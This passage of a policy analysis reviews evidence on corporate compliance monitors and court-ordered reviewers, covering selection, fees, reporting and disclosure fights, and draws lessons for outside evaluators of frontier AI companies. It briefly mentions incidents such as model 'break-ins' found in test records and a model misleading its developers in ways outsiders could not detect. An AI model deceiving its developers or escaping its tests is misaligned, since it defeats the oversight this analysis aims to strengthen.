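The matched comparisons are the researchers' main answer to the concern that monitored companies were different to begin with. The last row of the table is particularly useful because it pairs companies whose settlements required similar reforms in similar words, ignoring any passages about a monitor. If the reforms alone explained the fall in violations, the fall should have disappeared in this comparison. It remained but was somewhat smaller, and it passes only a looser statistical test than usual (chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten, instead of one in twenty). Matching companies on an existing measure of their integrity did not change the conclusion.

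Matching accounts only for measured differences. Prosecutors may have known things about a company that no database records, such as how sincere its managers seemed. Gallo and colleagues estimate that such unmeasured differences would have to be between 2 and 32 times as important as the measured ones to account for the whole result. They add that the use of monitors rose and fell with the politics of the administration in office, so whether a company got one depended partly on timing. That is reassuring, although they did not use this variation in a separate test.

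In the first matched comparison, the monitored companies already had about 17% fewer violations before any monitor arrived, in the years between the original misconduct and the settlement. This difference barely passes the looser significance test, and only in some versions of the analysis, and it does not appear in the other comparisons. If it is real, the monitors caused only part of the later fall in violations.

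The other problem is that the threat of prosecution usually ends when the monitor leaves, because both end with the settlement. Gallo and colleagues argue that an improvement that comes and goes with the monitor is easier to attribute to the monitor. The comparison partly accounts for the threat, since the unmonitored companies also stopped facing it when their settlements ended. However, the threat may have affected the monitored companies more, because their offences were worse. If so, some of their temporary improvement came from fear of prosecution and would have happened without a monitor.

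#### Violations that nobody recorded

The study counts only violations that led to penalties, so a drop in the count could mean that companies behaved better or that fewer violations came to light. Regulators might, for example, leave a company alone while a monitor is watching it.

Gallo and colleagues tested whether regulators were simply watching monitored companies less closely, and found no significant drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. This test is weaker than it sounds, because among companies that the agency ever inspected, the estimate is about 23% fewer inspections during the monitorship. That is as large as the fall in violations, though it narrowly misses even the looser standard for statistical significance. The better evidence against this explanation is that inspections stayed almost as low after the monitor left, when violations were apparently rising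 again. If less scrutiny explained the fall in violations, we would expect inspections and violations to recover together. The researchers also checked whether monitored companies faced fewer related lawsuits and regulatory cases, and found similar rates (92% against 87%). But those cases concerned the original offence, so they are weak evidence of how closely anyone was watching afterwards.

A monitor can also raise the number of recorded violations by uncovering hidden ones. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor found antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job. If monitors often uncover hidden violations, the true improvement was larger than the recorded one. Nobody knows which of these errors is bigger, and statistical matching cannot show which.

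Nearly half of the monitors (27 of 59) came with settlements over foreign bribery, but foreign bribery makes up only 2% of the violations in the data. Employment and environmental violations make up 62%. When Gallo and colleagues removed violations of the type that had led to each settlement, their results hardly changed. This is a sign of robustness, as they say, but it also means that the fall in violations was mostly in ordinary lawbreaking. A monitor appointed to stop bribery may have made a company more careful about overtime pay and waste disposal, but the study does not show whether the monitor also stopped the bribery.

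### How monitors might have their effect

Under Justice Department guidance, monitors should assess a company's ethics and compliance programme, so Gallo and colleagues looked for changes in what they call compliance norms, the accepted ways of behaving inside a company. They measured these norms from earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investment analysts, using only the question-and-answer part because it is harder to script. They used software to find words that appear in the transcripts in similar contexts to "ethics" and "compliance". A company's score for the year depends on the share of words that are on this list, with more weight on words that are rare in other transcripts.

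Gallo and colleagues estimate that the scores of monitored companies rose by 24 to 28%, relative to unmonitored ones, while the monitor was on site. The estimated rise for the years after the monitor left is slightly larger, but it is less precise and so not statistically significant. They write that the improvement did not last, but their estimates don't support this, because the lack of significance is not evidence of a relapse.

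They then ran a mediation test, which divides the monitor's effect on violations into a part that works through the compliance score and a part that works in any other way. Only the first part was significant, and they conclude that monitors reduce violations by improving norms. But the published estimate for that part is positive, which means that the path through compliance talk led to slightly more violations. Perhaps analysts ask more questions about compliance when a company is in trouble. The test therefore provides little evidence that monitors work by changing a company's culture. The score is also an indirect measure of how the rest of the staff behave, because it is based on what executives tell analysts.

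The researchers also examined which kinds of monitors do best. They identified 57 of the 59 monitors. Most were lawyers, 72% were former prosecutors, and a quarter had been monitors before. Companies whose monitor had previous experience, or stayed longer, had higher compliance scores that lasted after the monitor left. This is the paper's most hopeful result, and it fits the suggestion by Duflo and colleagues that a complicated client takes a long time to understand, but I would be wary of relying on it.

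Both links pass only the looser statistical test. The researchers tried about a dozen traits, so chance could easily produce one such result. Neither trait was detectably linked to the number of violations, which matters more than the score.

### What monitors cost

Companies rarely disclose what they pay for monitorships. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that the average monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million, including the monitor's team, and one reportedly cost $130 million. They put the total at about 2% of the average company's net income.

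Gallo and colleagues also found a possible cost to innovation: after the monitor left, monitored companies applied for fewer patents than unmonitored ones. The paper gives the gap as 43 patents, but the calculation uses logarithms, so the estimate works out at about 43%. The value of the patents, which the researchers judged from how share prices moved when the companies received them, fell by 56%. Spending on research had already dipped during the monitorship, which could explain the later drop in patents. The researchers suggest that monitored companies become more cautious, and that this may be why managers lose interest in compliance once the monitor leaves.

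The estimated effects are very large, but the evidence for them is fairly weak because all three results pass only the looser test. Companies with the worst offences may have fallen behind their rivals for other reasons. The researchers do not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, which would be hard without knowing how much harm the prevented violations would have caused.

### Other studies of companies

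No other study makes quite the same comparison. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compares companies that settled through deferred or non-prosecution agreements with companies that pleaded guilty, using cases from 2003 to 2018. A guilty plea brings a conviction but often little supervision afterwards.

Companies with agreements were less likely to be criminally prosecuted again, and less likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts. But they were more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. Shirley says this last result confirms what Gallo and colleagues found about violations after a monitor leaves. It is consistent with their finding but can't confirm it, because most companies with agreements never had a monitor. The two studies are also in some tension, because Gallo and colleagues found improvement in a count made up mostly of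 regulatory violations, the area where Shirley found that companies with agreements did worse. Both could be right if monitors help but the agreements around them deter less than a conviction does. Shirley's results on repeat prosecution may also be biased, because the department that negotiated the agreement decides whether to prosecute again, and it might not want to draw attention to a failed settlement.

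Two working papers examine whether monitors benefit companies. Shirley reports that Files and colleagues (2022) found that monitored companies paid lower audit fees and that their financial reports gained credibility, which suggests that auditors and investors see monitors as a benefit. *Do Compliance Monitors Provide Net Benefits to Firms?* (Amiram, Goncharov and Marangoni, 2021), which was still in preparation in 2022, examines a similar question for companies involved in bribery scandals.

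The results from Files and colleagues and from Gallo and colleagues are compatible, but together they give reason to doubt that trust in a company proves it has reformed. Outsiders may be right to trust a company's accounts more while a monitor is there. If they still trust the company after the monitor leaves, and its conduct has slipped back, it has a reputation it no longer deserves.

### Police departments with and without monitors

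The closest thing to a second test of monitors comes from American police departments. When the Justice Department finds a pattern of misconduct in a police department, it can negotiate a consent decree, which is a reform agreement that a judge enforces. The court often, but not always, appoints a team of monitors to oversee the decree. *Going Local* (Goh, 2020) used this variation to study whether federal intervention reduces police killings.

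The study covers more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016, 36 of which had some kind of federal intervention. Departments under a consent decree with a court-appointed monitor had 29% fewer deaths. Goh found no significant change under decrees without a monitor. Where the Justice Department only sent a letter of recommendations, which the police were free to ignore, deaths rose by 85%. Goh suggests that these departments may have seen the letter as a mild punishment and carried on as before.

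One strength of this study is its measure of harm. Official figures probably miss about half of the people American police kill, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, an independent database compiled from public records, news reports and contributions from the public. A police force can avoid recording a complaint much more easily than hide a death. The count also doesn't depend on the monitor or on how hard regulators look, which is the main uncertainty in the corporate study.

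The weakness is that there were only 36 departments, spread over several kinds of intervention, so a few cities could drive any of these results. The 85% rise after a letter looks more like an unstable estimate than a plausible effect of sending one. A significant fall in one group and no significant change in another also do not show that the groups differ. Courts may have appointed monitors where reform already had more support, or where deaths were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Even so, two studies of very different organisations both found that harm was about a quarter lower under a monitor.

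They do not both show that the improvement fades. Goh notes that other researchers doubt whether police reforms survive the end of a decree, but the 29% figure does not show whether they do. A decree can also end early for political reasons. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Justice Department moved to throw out its agreements with Minneapolis and Louisville. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) still lists lasting change among the persistent questions about monitorships.

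### What carries over to AI companies

Nobody will be able to repeat the study by Gallo and colleagues for frontier AI. They had 193 settlements and two decades of records, and their estimate of the monitor's effect still has a margin of error from 6% to 37%. Suppose each AI company had one serious incident a year on average, and an outside reviewer cut this by a quarter. A study would need roughly 220 years of company records with a reviewer and another 220 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five companies with a reviewer and five without would take 44 years to produce those records, and longer if serious incidents are rarer than one a year.

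A reviewer could get an answer sooner by tracking more frequent problems, such as how often staff skipped a required safety test, how long known faults stayed open, or how many near misses occurred. Gallo and colleagues did roughly this when they counted violations of every kind. Their monitors may have improved routine compliance without preventing a repeat of the serious offence that led to their appointment. An AI company could likewise get better at completing its safety paperwork without reducing the chance of a disaster. Such measures are useful only if there is good reason to think that the small failures lead to the large ones.

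There is also no equivalent of Violation Tracker for AI companies, and recorded incidents depend even more on who is looking. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins by searching its own test records. A company that had not searched would have reported none and looked safer. A new reviewer may well increase the number of known incidents, and for a while that would be a good sign. To compare one year with the next, a reviewer would have to report how much it searched as well as what it found. Some failures, such as a break-in at another organisation, leave traces with the victim, so outsiders could compile their own count, as Fatal Encounters does, but that would not work for a model that misled its developers inside the company.

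The results also come from companies that faced prosecution, unlike the AI companies that have invited reviewers in. Monitors had some effect beyond the threat of prosecution, but none of these studies shows what a reviewer achieves without that threat. The closest comparison is the police departments that received only recommendations, where the result was bad but too uncertain to rely on much.

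The evidence favours reviewers who stay at a company. Corporate monitors stayed for 31 months on average, and the benefits still seem to have largely disappeared after they left. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are therefore unlikely to change the company's habits permanently, however useful its findings. METR's continuing access at Anthropic fits the evidence better, provided that METR remains independent over time. The studies of corporate monitors cannot test whether long-term reviewers remain independent, because monitors leave, whereas bank examiners may stay for years.

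The possible harm to innovation is harder to apply to AI companies. Frontier companies do not depend on patents the way drug companies do, and a reviewer's fees would be small compared with what they spend on computing. If a reviewer made an AI company more cautious, the company would see that as a drawback, but the public may want the review to prevent some risky experiments. Caution could also slow down safety research, so it would matter which projects the company dropped.

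Companies that do not want a permanent reviewer could use a temporary one to help make lasting changes. In the corporate data, the settlements that changed boards and financial controls had the most durable results. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a board committee that must approve risky training runs, or a control that prevents staff from starting one until the required tests are complete. A later reviewer could check whether either was still in force without waiting for an accident.

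## Government records and interviews on how monitors are chosen, paid and supervised

Much of the evidence on how monitors get the job, who can object to their bills and who reads their reports comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The statistical studies, which compare organisations that had monitors with those that did not, contain little evidence on these questions. The GAO released its findings in three parts, all titled *Corporate Crime*: testimony by Larence in June and November 2009, and the full report that December.

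GAO staff identified 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed between 1993 and September 2009. The department had kept no central count, so the staff compiled the list from official records, academic papers, websites and press releases. They read every agreement except one that a court had sealed, and interviewed prosecutors in 13 offices, representatives of 20 companies, and 11 monitors.

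Government records and interviews are good evidence of how monitorships are run, such as who proposed a monitor and what the contract allowed, but poor evidence of their effects, because nobody compared the monitored companies with similar unmonitored ones. The GAO also chose its interviewees for their experience with particular agreements rather than at random, so its counts may not hold for monitorships in general.

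### Who became a monitor

Of the 152 agreements, 48 required a monitor, and by late 2009 companies had hired 42 different ones. At least 23 of the 42 had worked for the Justice Department, 13 had not, four were firms, and the GAO could not trace the careers of the other two. Eight of the 23 had once worked in the office overseeing the agreement, though on average they had left the department almost 15 years earlier. Corporate Counsel (2007), a magazine for company lawyers, had similarly found that at least 17 of 25 monitors in a smaller set of agreements were former federal prosecutors.

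Five of the 13 monitored companies that Larence reported on thought that having worked at the department could make a monitor less impartial. They feared the monitor would favour the department, the opposite of the problem in Gujarat, but none could cite a case of this. Five companies had actively looked for someone with department experience. Former prosecutors' lack of expertise in other fields may be a more serious drawback. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that lawyers and former prosecutors dominate monitoring even where the original failure was in engineering or finance. A former prosecutor could find out whether an AI company's managers had ignored a warning, but would need technical colleagues to judge whether a test of a model was any good.

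Prosecutors had the final say over the monitor in all but one of the 26 monitored agreements that Larence covered in June. The company proposed one or more names in 12 of them, both sides drew up lists in three, and prosecutors chose the monitor themselves in seven. When prosecutors supplied the names, they generally relied on people they or their colleagues knew. That is a reasonable way to find someone competent, but it looks bad when the job is lucrative. *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships* (Haugh and Chen, 2025) recounts the case that caused the most trouble, which involved Zimmer, a maker of medical devices. Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, gave the monitorship to the firm of John Ashcroft, the former attorney general under whom Christie had served, without giving anyone else a chance to bid.

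The department issued new selection rules in March 2008, and the GAO concluded that prosecutors had followed them in all four appointments made since then. For two of the four, the GAO relied on what officials remembered. In one case, the file did not show who had reviewed the candidates. In the other, the deputy attorney general's office had approved the choice by telephone without a written record, so officials had to track down the people who had been on the call, one of whom had left the department. After the GAO complained, the department introduced a checklist, and it could produce completed copies for the next two appointments.

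Selecting a monitor usually took about two months, but one appointment took 15 months and two other positions were still vacant after 17. The department said the delays occurred because it was hard to find people with the right experience and no conflict of interest. Finding monitors for AI companies would probably be hard for the same reason, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for one of these companies or might want to.

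### How the department selects a monitor now

The 2008 rules, issued by acting Deputy Attorney General Craig Morford, required a committee to consider the candidates and the deputy attorney general's office to approve the choice. A 2018 memorandum by Brian Benczkowski, then head of the department's Criminal Division, put in writing that division's procedures and its committee's membership. In 2021 and 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew earlier guidance that treated monitors as an exception. Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023) reported that the department planned to use more of them.

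The memorandum of 12 May 2025 by Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, replaced the division's earlier selection memoranda but kept Morford's principles. Before anyone looks for a monitor, the head of the division must agree that the company needs one. Prosecutors must consider how likely the crime is to recur and to harm American interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company, how good the company's compliance programme is, and whether the company can test that programme itself.

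1. The company nominates three to five candidates, normally within 20 business days of signing the agreement, and says which one it prefers.
2. The prosecutors on the case and their supervisors interview every candidate. They can reject any or all of them and ask for more names. If the company cannot or will not propose anyone acceptable, they can draw up a list of their own.
3. The prosecutors recommend one candidate, in writing, to a standing committee of three senior officials and an ethics officer, which votes.
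4. The head of the Criminal Division agrees or disagrees with the committee, but may not appoint or veto a candidate alone.
5. The deputy attorney general's office makes the final decision. The two sides aim to finish within 60 business days of signing.

Candidates for monitor must certify that they have not worked for the company in the previous two years and have no financial interest in it or relationship with its staff. The company must certify that it will not employ the monitor, or anyone on the monitor's team, for at least two years after the job ends. Prosecutors and committee members must certify that they have followed the rules on financial, personal and political ties. Prosecutors must also keep the recommendation and the approvals on file, which deals with the gap the GAO found.

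These rules would meet Bak-Coleman's objection about AI evaluators with pending job offers. No matching two-year gap applies to former Justice Department staff, so a prosecutor could in principle become a monitor soon after leaving the department.

The greater weakness is that prosecutors, though they can refuse a bad candidate, normally choose from a list of people the company was willing to have. A monitor who wants further appointments therefore still has some reason to be known as easy to work with. Haugh and Chen object that the department does not require companies to advertise for candidates. When the New York Racing Association needed a monitor after scheming with its betting clerks to evade taxes, the court advertised the post and the judge picked from the applicants. But even the current procedure gives the government a veto, which nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has over the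 evaluators those companies invite in.

### Hourly fees and monthly bills

The monitor and the company set the monitor's fee in a separate contract. Among the 13 companies that answered a GAO survey, hourly rates ranged from $290 to $895, and total monthly bills ranged from $8,000 to $2.1 million. Nine of the 13 thought the total was reasonable for the work, and three did not.

Companies complained more about the amount of work than about the rate. One told the GAO that 20 to 30 lawyers were billing it every day, and that the monitor's team had attended a community service meeting although the case was about securities fraud. A monitor who charges by the hour earns more by widening the inquiry, and can often justify this because there is nearly always something else worth checking. The monitor also advises the government on whether the company has reformed, which gives the monitor some influence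 over when the work ends.

Other ways of paying have faults too. Ashcroft's firm charged Zimmer a flat $750,000 a month plus $250,000 in monthly expenses. Its bills came to $7.5 million in the first five months and between $28 million and $52 million in total. Each request for payment had a single line for services rendered. A flat monthly fee still rewards a monitor for staying longer, and it doesn't reward hard work in the meantime. A flat fee for the whole job, like the one in Gujarat, removes the incentive to stay longer, but a monitor can then profit by skipping work unless somebody checks.

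A monitor's large bill may still be good value. Herbert Stern, a former judge, charged $500 an hour, down from his usual $750, to monitor a public medical university in New Jersey after a Medicaid fraud case. The bills reached $7.2 million in 16 months. Christie, defending his appointment of Stern against critics, said the monitor had found $243 million of waste and fraud. If that figure is right, the fees were about 3% of it, though finding waste doesn't mean recovering the money.

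Galeotti's memorandum now requires every settlement with a monitor to cap the hourly rate, but it does not set the level. A cap does little by itself, since a monitor whose rate falls by 20% can make up the loss by billing 25% more hours. The memorandum also requires a budget, which is a stronger control. The monitor must submit a budget for the whole job, then a new estimate before each phase of the review. The Criminal Division must approve each estimate, and the monitor cannot collect more without its written permission.

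This should discourage padding, but a monitor who discovers an unexpected problem must ask for money to pursue it from prosecutors who have been told to keep costs down. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a fixed allowance of computing time could run out just as a test produces something odd. A reserve that the reviewer could spend without asking, and account for later, would reduce this risk at modest cost.

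### When the company and the monitor disagree

In the agreements the GAO studied, the department had a settlement with the company and the company had a contract with the monitor, but the department had no contract with the monitor, so nobody was fully in charge of the monitor's work. A senior department lawyer told the GAO that the department could not compel a monitor to write the reports a settlement required. The lawyer thought the company was responsible for making the monitor do the job.

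Of eight companies with complaints about their monitors, three did not know that they could raise them with the Justice Department. Four did know, but three of those were reluctant to do so for fear of repercussions. Another company asked a federal prosecutor to step in over fees before it signed the monitor's contract. The prosecutor told it to sort the matter out quickly, and it signed at the price it had objected to because it did not want to start the monitorship with a quarrel. One company's monitor failed to submit the twice-yearly reports for the first two years, then charged heavily to catch up. The company said that the first report contained numerous errors and that it had no time to correct them before prosecutors received the report.

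Most companies also had no clear right to dismiss a monitor. Of the 13 contracts in the GAO survey, seven had no terms on dismissal, three prohibited it, and only one clearly allowed it, with the department's agreement. In *Written Statement of Vikramaditya Khanna* (2009), the Michigan law professor argued to Congress that monitors who are so hard to remove face little pressure to perform well. He suggested a central register of qualified monitors to encourage competition. Until a competitive market developed, he said, monitors with wide powers might owe legal duties to the company's shareholders.

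Khanna is right that somebody should be able to dismiss a bad monitor, but it should not be the company. Duties to shareholders would also give the monitor a reason to favour the company whenever a finding was likely to hurt the share price. The one contract that required the department's consent for dismissal is a better model, because the company can complain about the monitor but cannot dismiss it alone. An AI company could similarly need the consent of a body outside its management to replace an evaluator, so that it could do so for incompetence but not for unwelcome findings.

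The 2025 memorandum settles some of these questions. Each settlement must describe how to replace a monitor, and the company, the monitor and the prosecutors must all meet at least twice a year. One stated purpose is to prevent "monitor overreach". The memorandum provides less help to a monitor whom the company is obstructing. Stern had power over almost every part of the university except teaching and research, and still learned from a newspaper that it had paid $2.2 million to a whistle-blower. Wide formal powers do not help a reviewer get a document they have never heard of. This is a reason to give AI evaluators the means to search a company's records themselves.

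### Paying for results

Haugh and Chen propose paying monitors for "proven and measurable outcomes" instead of by the hour. A monitor would measure how staff behave at the start, introduce changes, and measure again. They would judge success by whether employees make more ethical decisions, because that would suggest that the improvement will last after the monitor leaves. They also propose a federal Office of Monitorships to develop common methods, though they did not expect the idea to make progress in the political climate of 2025.

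The complaint that nobody defines success is fair. Paul McNulty, a former deputy attorney general who supported the use of monitors, admitted to Corporate Counsel in 2007 that there was no proof of their benefits. Two years later, the GAO found that the Justice Department had no measure of whether its settlements worked. The officials, monitors and companies the GAO consulted suggested measuring whether the company offended again and whether it completed the terms of its agreement. Department officials were wary of tracking repeat offenses, saying they had neither the resources nor the mission to watch a company for years after a settlement ended.

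The department adopted a version of the second. From 2010 it produced an annual count of agreements that had ended successfully or unsuccessfully, and the GAO closed its recommendation. This count is a weak test, because the prosecutors who negotiated an agreement also decide whether the company has complied, and almost every company passes. Among the 152 agreements, the GAO knew of one company that the department had prosecuted for a breach and two that had their agreements extended. A few years after Ashcroft's firm had monitored Zimmer, the company needed another monitor for bribing foreign officials, and then another when it broke the bribery agreement.

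If monitors' pay depended on results, it would matter even more who measured the results. Monitors would be marking their own work if they did the measuring, and the company wants good results so that the monitorship can end. Prosecutors would be more independent, but they have an interest in showing that their settlements succeed. That leaves a separate body, such as the proposed office, using staff who had no part in the settlement or the monitoring.

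Even an honest evaluator would struggle to judge a monitor by counting violations. Figures from Gallo and colleagues imply that an average company would have about six recorded violations during a typical monitorship. If violations occur independently and at a steady rate, a monitor who changed nothing would still see four or fewer about 29% of the time, and one who cut the underlying rate by a quarter would see six or more about 30% of the time. A bonus based on that count would mostly reward luck, and would penalize a monitor like Stern for uncovering unrecorded offences. Surveys and tests of employees would provide more data, but managers can coach staff for them. Because the benefits of monitors seem to fade, the last measurement should come a year or two after the monitor leaves, with part of the fee held back until then.

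A deeper problem is that a monitor both helps the company improve and tells the government whether it has. Payment for improvement suits the first job but undermines the second, because it gives the monitor a financial reason to report success. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this by paying auditors for accurate readings, regardless of how much the plant polluted. Similarly, OpenAI could sensibly pay a consultant for each fault the consultant fixes in a training run, but it should not pay an evaluator more for concluding that the run is safe.

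### Where the reports go

Most monitors report to prosecutors in writing. Of the 26 agreements in Larence's June testimony, 22 required this, and 13 called for a report every three or four months. The company normally receives the reports too, and *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* describes the result as a split allegiance. Of 12 judges who had handled deferred prosecution agreements and answered the GAO's questions, ten had received nothing from the monitor. The public usually sees nothing, and two long court battles show how hard it is to change that.

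The first concerned HSBC, the British bank, which settled US criminal charges in 2012 after its American arm let through about $881 million in drug money. The five-year settlement provided for a monitor, whose reports were to stay private. The trial judge, John Gleeson, approved it on condition that the court could supervise how the parties carried it out, and ordered them to file quarterly updates. In the April 2015 update, prosecutors wrote that the monitor believed HSBC was acting in good faith but had moved too slowly in some respects. Senior managers in one line of business had also failed to cooperate properly with the bank's own compliance reviews.

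Gleeson then ordered the government to hand over the monitor's full report. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore, a member of the public with his own complaint against HSBC, wrote to the court that the report might be relevant to his complaint. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to publish the report and granted it, with redactions and with five of the six appendices kept secret. The government and HSBC appealed and won. In *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that a judge has no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless there are signs of official misconduct. The report therefore had no bearing on Gleeson's work at that stage, and the public had no right to see it as a court record. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*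 notes that Rosemary Pooler, one of the three appeals judges, agreed with the result but urged Congress to give courts the power to supervise these agreements.

So the public learned about the uncooperative managers only because a judge had demanded updates that, under the appeals court's reading of the law, he had no power to demand. In 2019 the news company BuzzFeed and its reporter Jason Leopold sued for the same report under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions. In *Leopold v. DOJ* (D.D.C.), the federal trial court in Washington denied both sides' requests for judgment in March 2025 and later ruled for the department, by which time the thousand-page report was more than ten years old.

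Journalists had slightly more success seeking records about Siemens's monitor. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, made more than 150 recommendations in that role, according to *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (D.D.C. 2018). In 2013 the nonprofit newsroom 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for Waigel's work plans and reports, and for records of how he had checked Siemens's compliance. *Monitoring the Monitor* (Inside Government Contracts, 2018) lists the full request. The department refused, the newsroom sued, and in 2018 the court ruled partly for each side.

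The newsroom's law firm, DWT (2018), called this a victory. Weil's *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information* (2018) warned companies that they could no longer presume that what they gave a monitor would stay confidential. Both may have overstated its importance. According to the Department of Justice's *100Reporters LLC v. DOJ* (2018), the court found that the department had withheld too much as commercial secrets, because some of the documents were mostly general descriptions of the monitor's activities, with few details about Siemens's business. By that test, the passages easiest to obtain are also likely to be the least informative about whether the company has reformed.

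### The argument over publication

*Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, which Martinez published under the name Root, sets out the arguments for and against making monitors' reports public. Supporters of publication think outside readers would provide an extra check on whether a company is improving. Opponents think employees will speak more frankly to a monitor if their words will not appear in public. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In the HSBC case, the government also argued that publishing the report would show criminals the weak points in the bank's controls.

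The road-map argument is a strong reason to withhold some parts of a report, but not all of it. For example, the news that some managers had obstructed compliance reviews was of no use to money launderers. The argument is stronger for AI companies, because a description of a flaw in the safeguards could help somebody exploit it. The argument that employees would be less candid if reports were published is also plausible, though neither side has measured the effect. It applies mainly to names and quotations, which an editor can remove. Any gain in candour also has to be weighed against the effect of secrecy on monitors, who can write careless or lenient reports knowing that only the company and a few prosecutors will read them.

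In a 2023 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Martinez proposed public reporting of monitorship outcomes. This is a smaller demand than publishing the monitors' reports, so it is harder to refuse. A short public statement could give the number of recommendations the monitor made, the number the company had carried out, the access it had denied, and the monitor's view of whether the reforms were working. Only trade secrets and security details would need to stay in a confidential version. The monitor should write the public statement, because a company or prosecutor could leave out the bad news.

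According to a review in Jotwell, Martinez had earlier argued against uniform transparency rules because monitorships differ so much. That caution is sensible about how much detail to release, but every monitorship could produce a basic statement of outcomes. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is already more transparent than most corporate monitorships in one respect, because Transluce will publish the company's refusals to grant access.

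## Four cases of reviewers ordered by regulators or courts

Governments often order a company to accept an outside reviewer but leave the company to find and pay one. American bank regulators did this with mortgage companies and Standard Chartered, a British bank, as did the Federal Trade Commission with Facebook. Prosecutors at first required no reviewer at Boeing, then tried to choose one themselves, and finally let Boeing propose one. Official documents and press reports cover each case from the terms of engagement to the result.

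### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In September 2010, allegations surfaced that several mortgage servicers had signed court papers without checking them. Servicers are the companies that collect payments on home loans and start foreclosures when borrowers fall behind. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) reports that in April 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and a third agency ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants. Each consultant had to review a servicer's foreclosure files from 2009 and 2010, find borrowers who had lost money through the servicer's errors, and recommend compensation. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible.

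The servicers proposed the consultants. The regulators then examined each candidate's independence, approved the contracts and published them with redactions. This vetting had some effect, since the OCC dismissed one consultant over its independence, but not until May 2012, more than a year after the orders.

The bigger problem was that the regulators never settled how the consultants should look for errors. One consultant had about 2,600 test questions, while another had 16,000. The regulators issued 29 joint pieces of guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, and consultants complained that the changes made them retrain their staff and redo files. A single loan file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. Some of the guidance was also vague. Consultants had to decide whether servicers' fees were "reasonable and customary", and nearly all of them turned to the guidelines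 that mortgage investors use, but not all used the same version.

Sampling is the clearest example. Nobody could read every file, so consultants sorted loans into categories and examined a sample from most categories. The regulators told them to aim for a margin of error of 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, but did not say what error rate to expect, which also affects the required sample size. Consultants assumed a rate of zero in eight of the 14 reviews, 3% in three and 10% in three. As a result, some examined about 100 loans in a category and others about 370.

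Although the companies were under orders because of their errors, expecting no errors in a sample made a consultant quicker to investigate, because a single error was enough to prompt more work. If 3% of the files in a category were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain no faulty files only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample was good evidence that the true rate was lower. GAO compares a consultant who looked further after a single error with another who would do so only after finding five.

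Suppose the first consultant sampled 100 files and the second 370, and that 1% of the files at each servicer were faulty. The first would look further about 63% of the time and the second about 31%. Two borrowers with the same complaint could therefore have very different chances of getting compensation, although one of the regulators' stated goals was to treat similar borrowers alike. Small samples also made it harder to investigate further, because a consultant can learn little from one or two faulty files about what went wrong or where to look next.

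The regulators also had no way of telling when a consultant had done enough. Federal Reserve staff expected consultants to continue until their samples turned up no more errors, but GAO points out that most of the errors could still be undiscovered at that point. A random sample of all a servicer's borrowers would have let them estimate how many people the servicer had harmed. If the estimate was 20,000, for example, and the consultant had found 5,000, the consultant had more to do. The regulators did not require such a sample. Most consultants drew one anyway, but the samples ranged from about 100 to 6,500 loans and nobody had designed them for this purpose.

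In January 2013 the regulators ended the review for 11 of the 14 servicers, which accounted for nearly 90% of the eligible borrowers. The consultants then had more than 800,000 loans on their list, and according to OCC staff, no consultant had yet submitted a plan for the second round of searching. The 11 servicers agreed to pay $3.4 billion in cash, an average of roughly $900 per borrower, and to provide $5.4 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. A borrower's payment depended on the loan's category, whether or not anyone had found that the servicer did something wrong.

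The regulators said they had considered the delays in paying borrowers, the cost of the reviews and how much money borrowers were likely to receive. GAO did not judge whether they made the right choice, and quick payments may well have been better for most borrowers than several more years of file reviews. But the regulators had given up on the review's main purpose, which was to establish whom the servicers had harmed.

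Nobody could have compared or added up the consultants' results even if every consultant had been honest, and there is no evidence here that most of them favoured the servicers. The AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors could have the same problem if each agrees a separate method with a separate firm. To avoid it, somebody other than the companies would have to decide in advance which records every auditor must sample, how many, and how many faults should trigger a full search.

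### Standard Chartered and Deloitte

Deloitte's financial advisory arm favoured its client, Standard Chartered, and an email records why. According to *Consulting Work at New York Financial Institutions*, a 2013 blog summary of the regulator's announcement, the bank signed an agreement in 2004 with the New York State Banking Department and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about weaknesses in its compliance. Deloitte then worked for the bank's New York branch on its anti-money-laundering controls and wrote a report that went to the state regulator.

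One recommendation in Deloitte's draft concerned how a bank could manipulate the messages sent with international payments to evade money-laundering controls. Standard Chartered asked Deloitte to delete the recommendation, according to a news report republished by Comsure, a compliance firm. A Deloitte partner wrote in an email that the firm had agreed because the passage was "too politically sensitive" for both the bank and Deloitte. "That is why I drafted the watered-down version", the partner added.

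New York's Department of Financial Services, which by then regulated the state's banks, announced its findings in June 2013. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, the department concluded that Deloitte had removed the recommendation mainly because Standard Chartered objected, and had not shown the autonomy that such work requires. Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013) adds that Deloitte had also given Standard Chartered confidential information from other banks. Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money.

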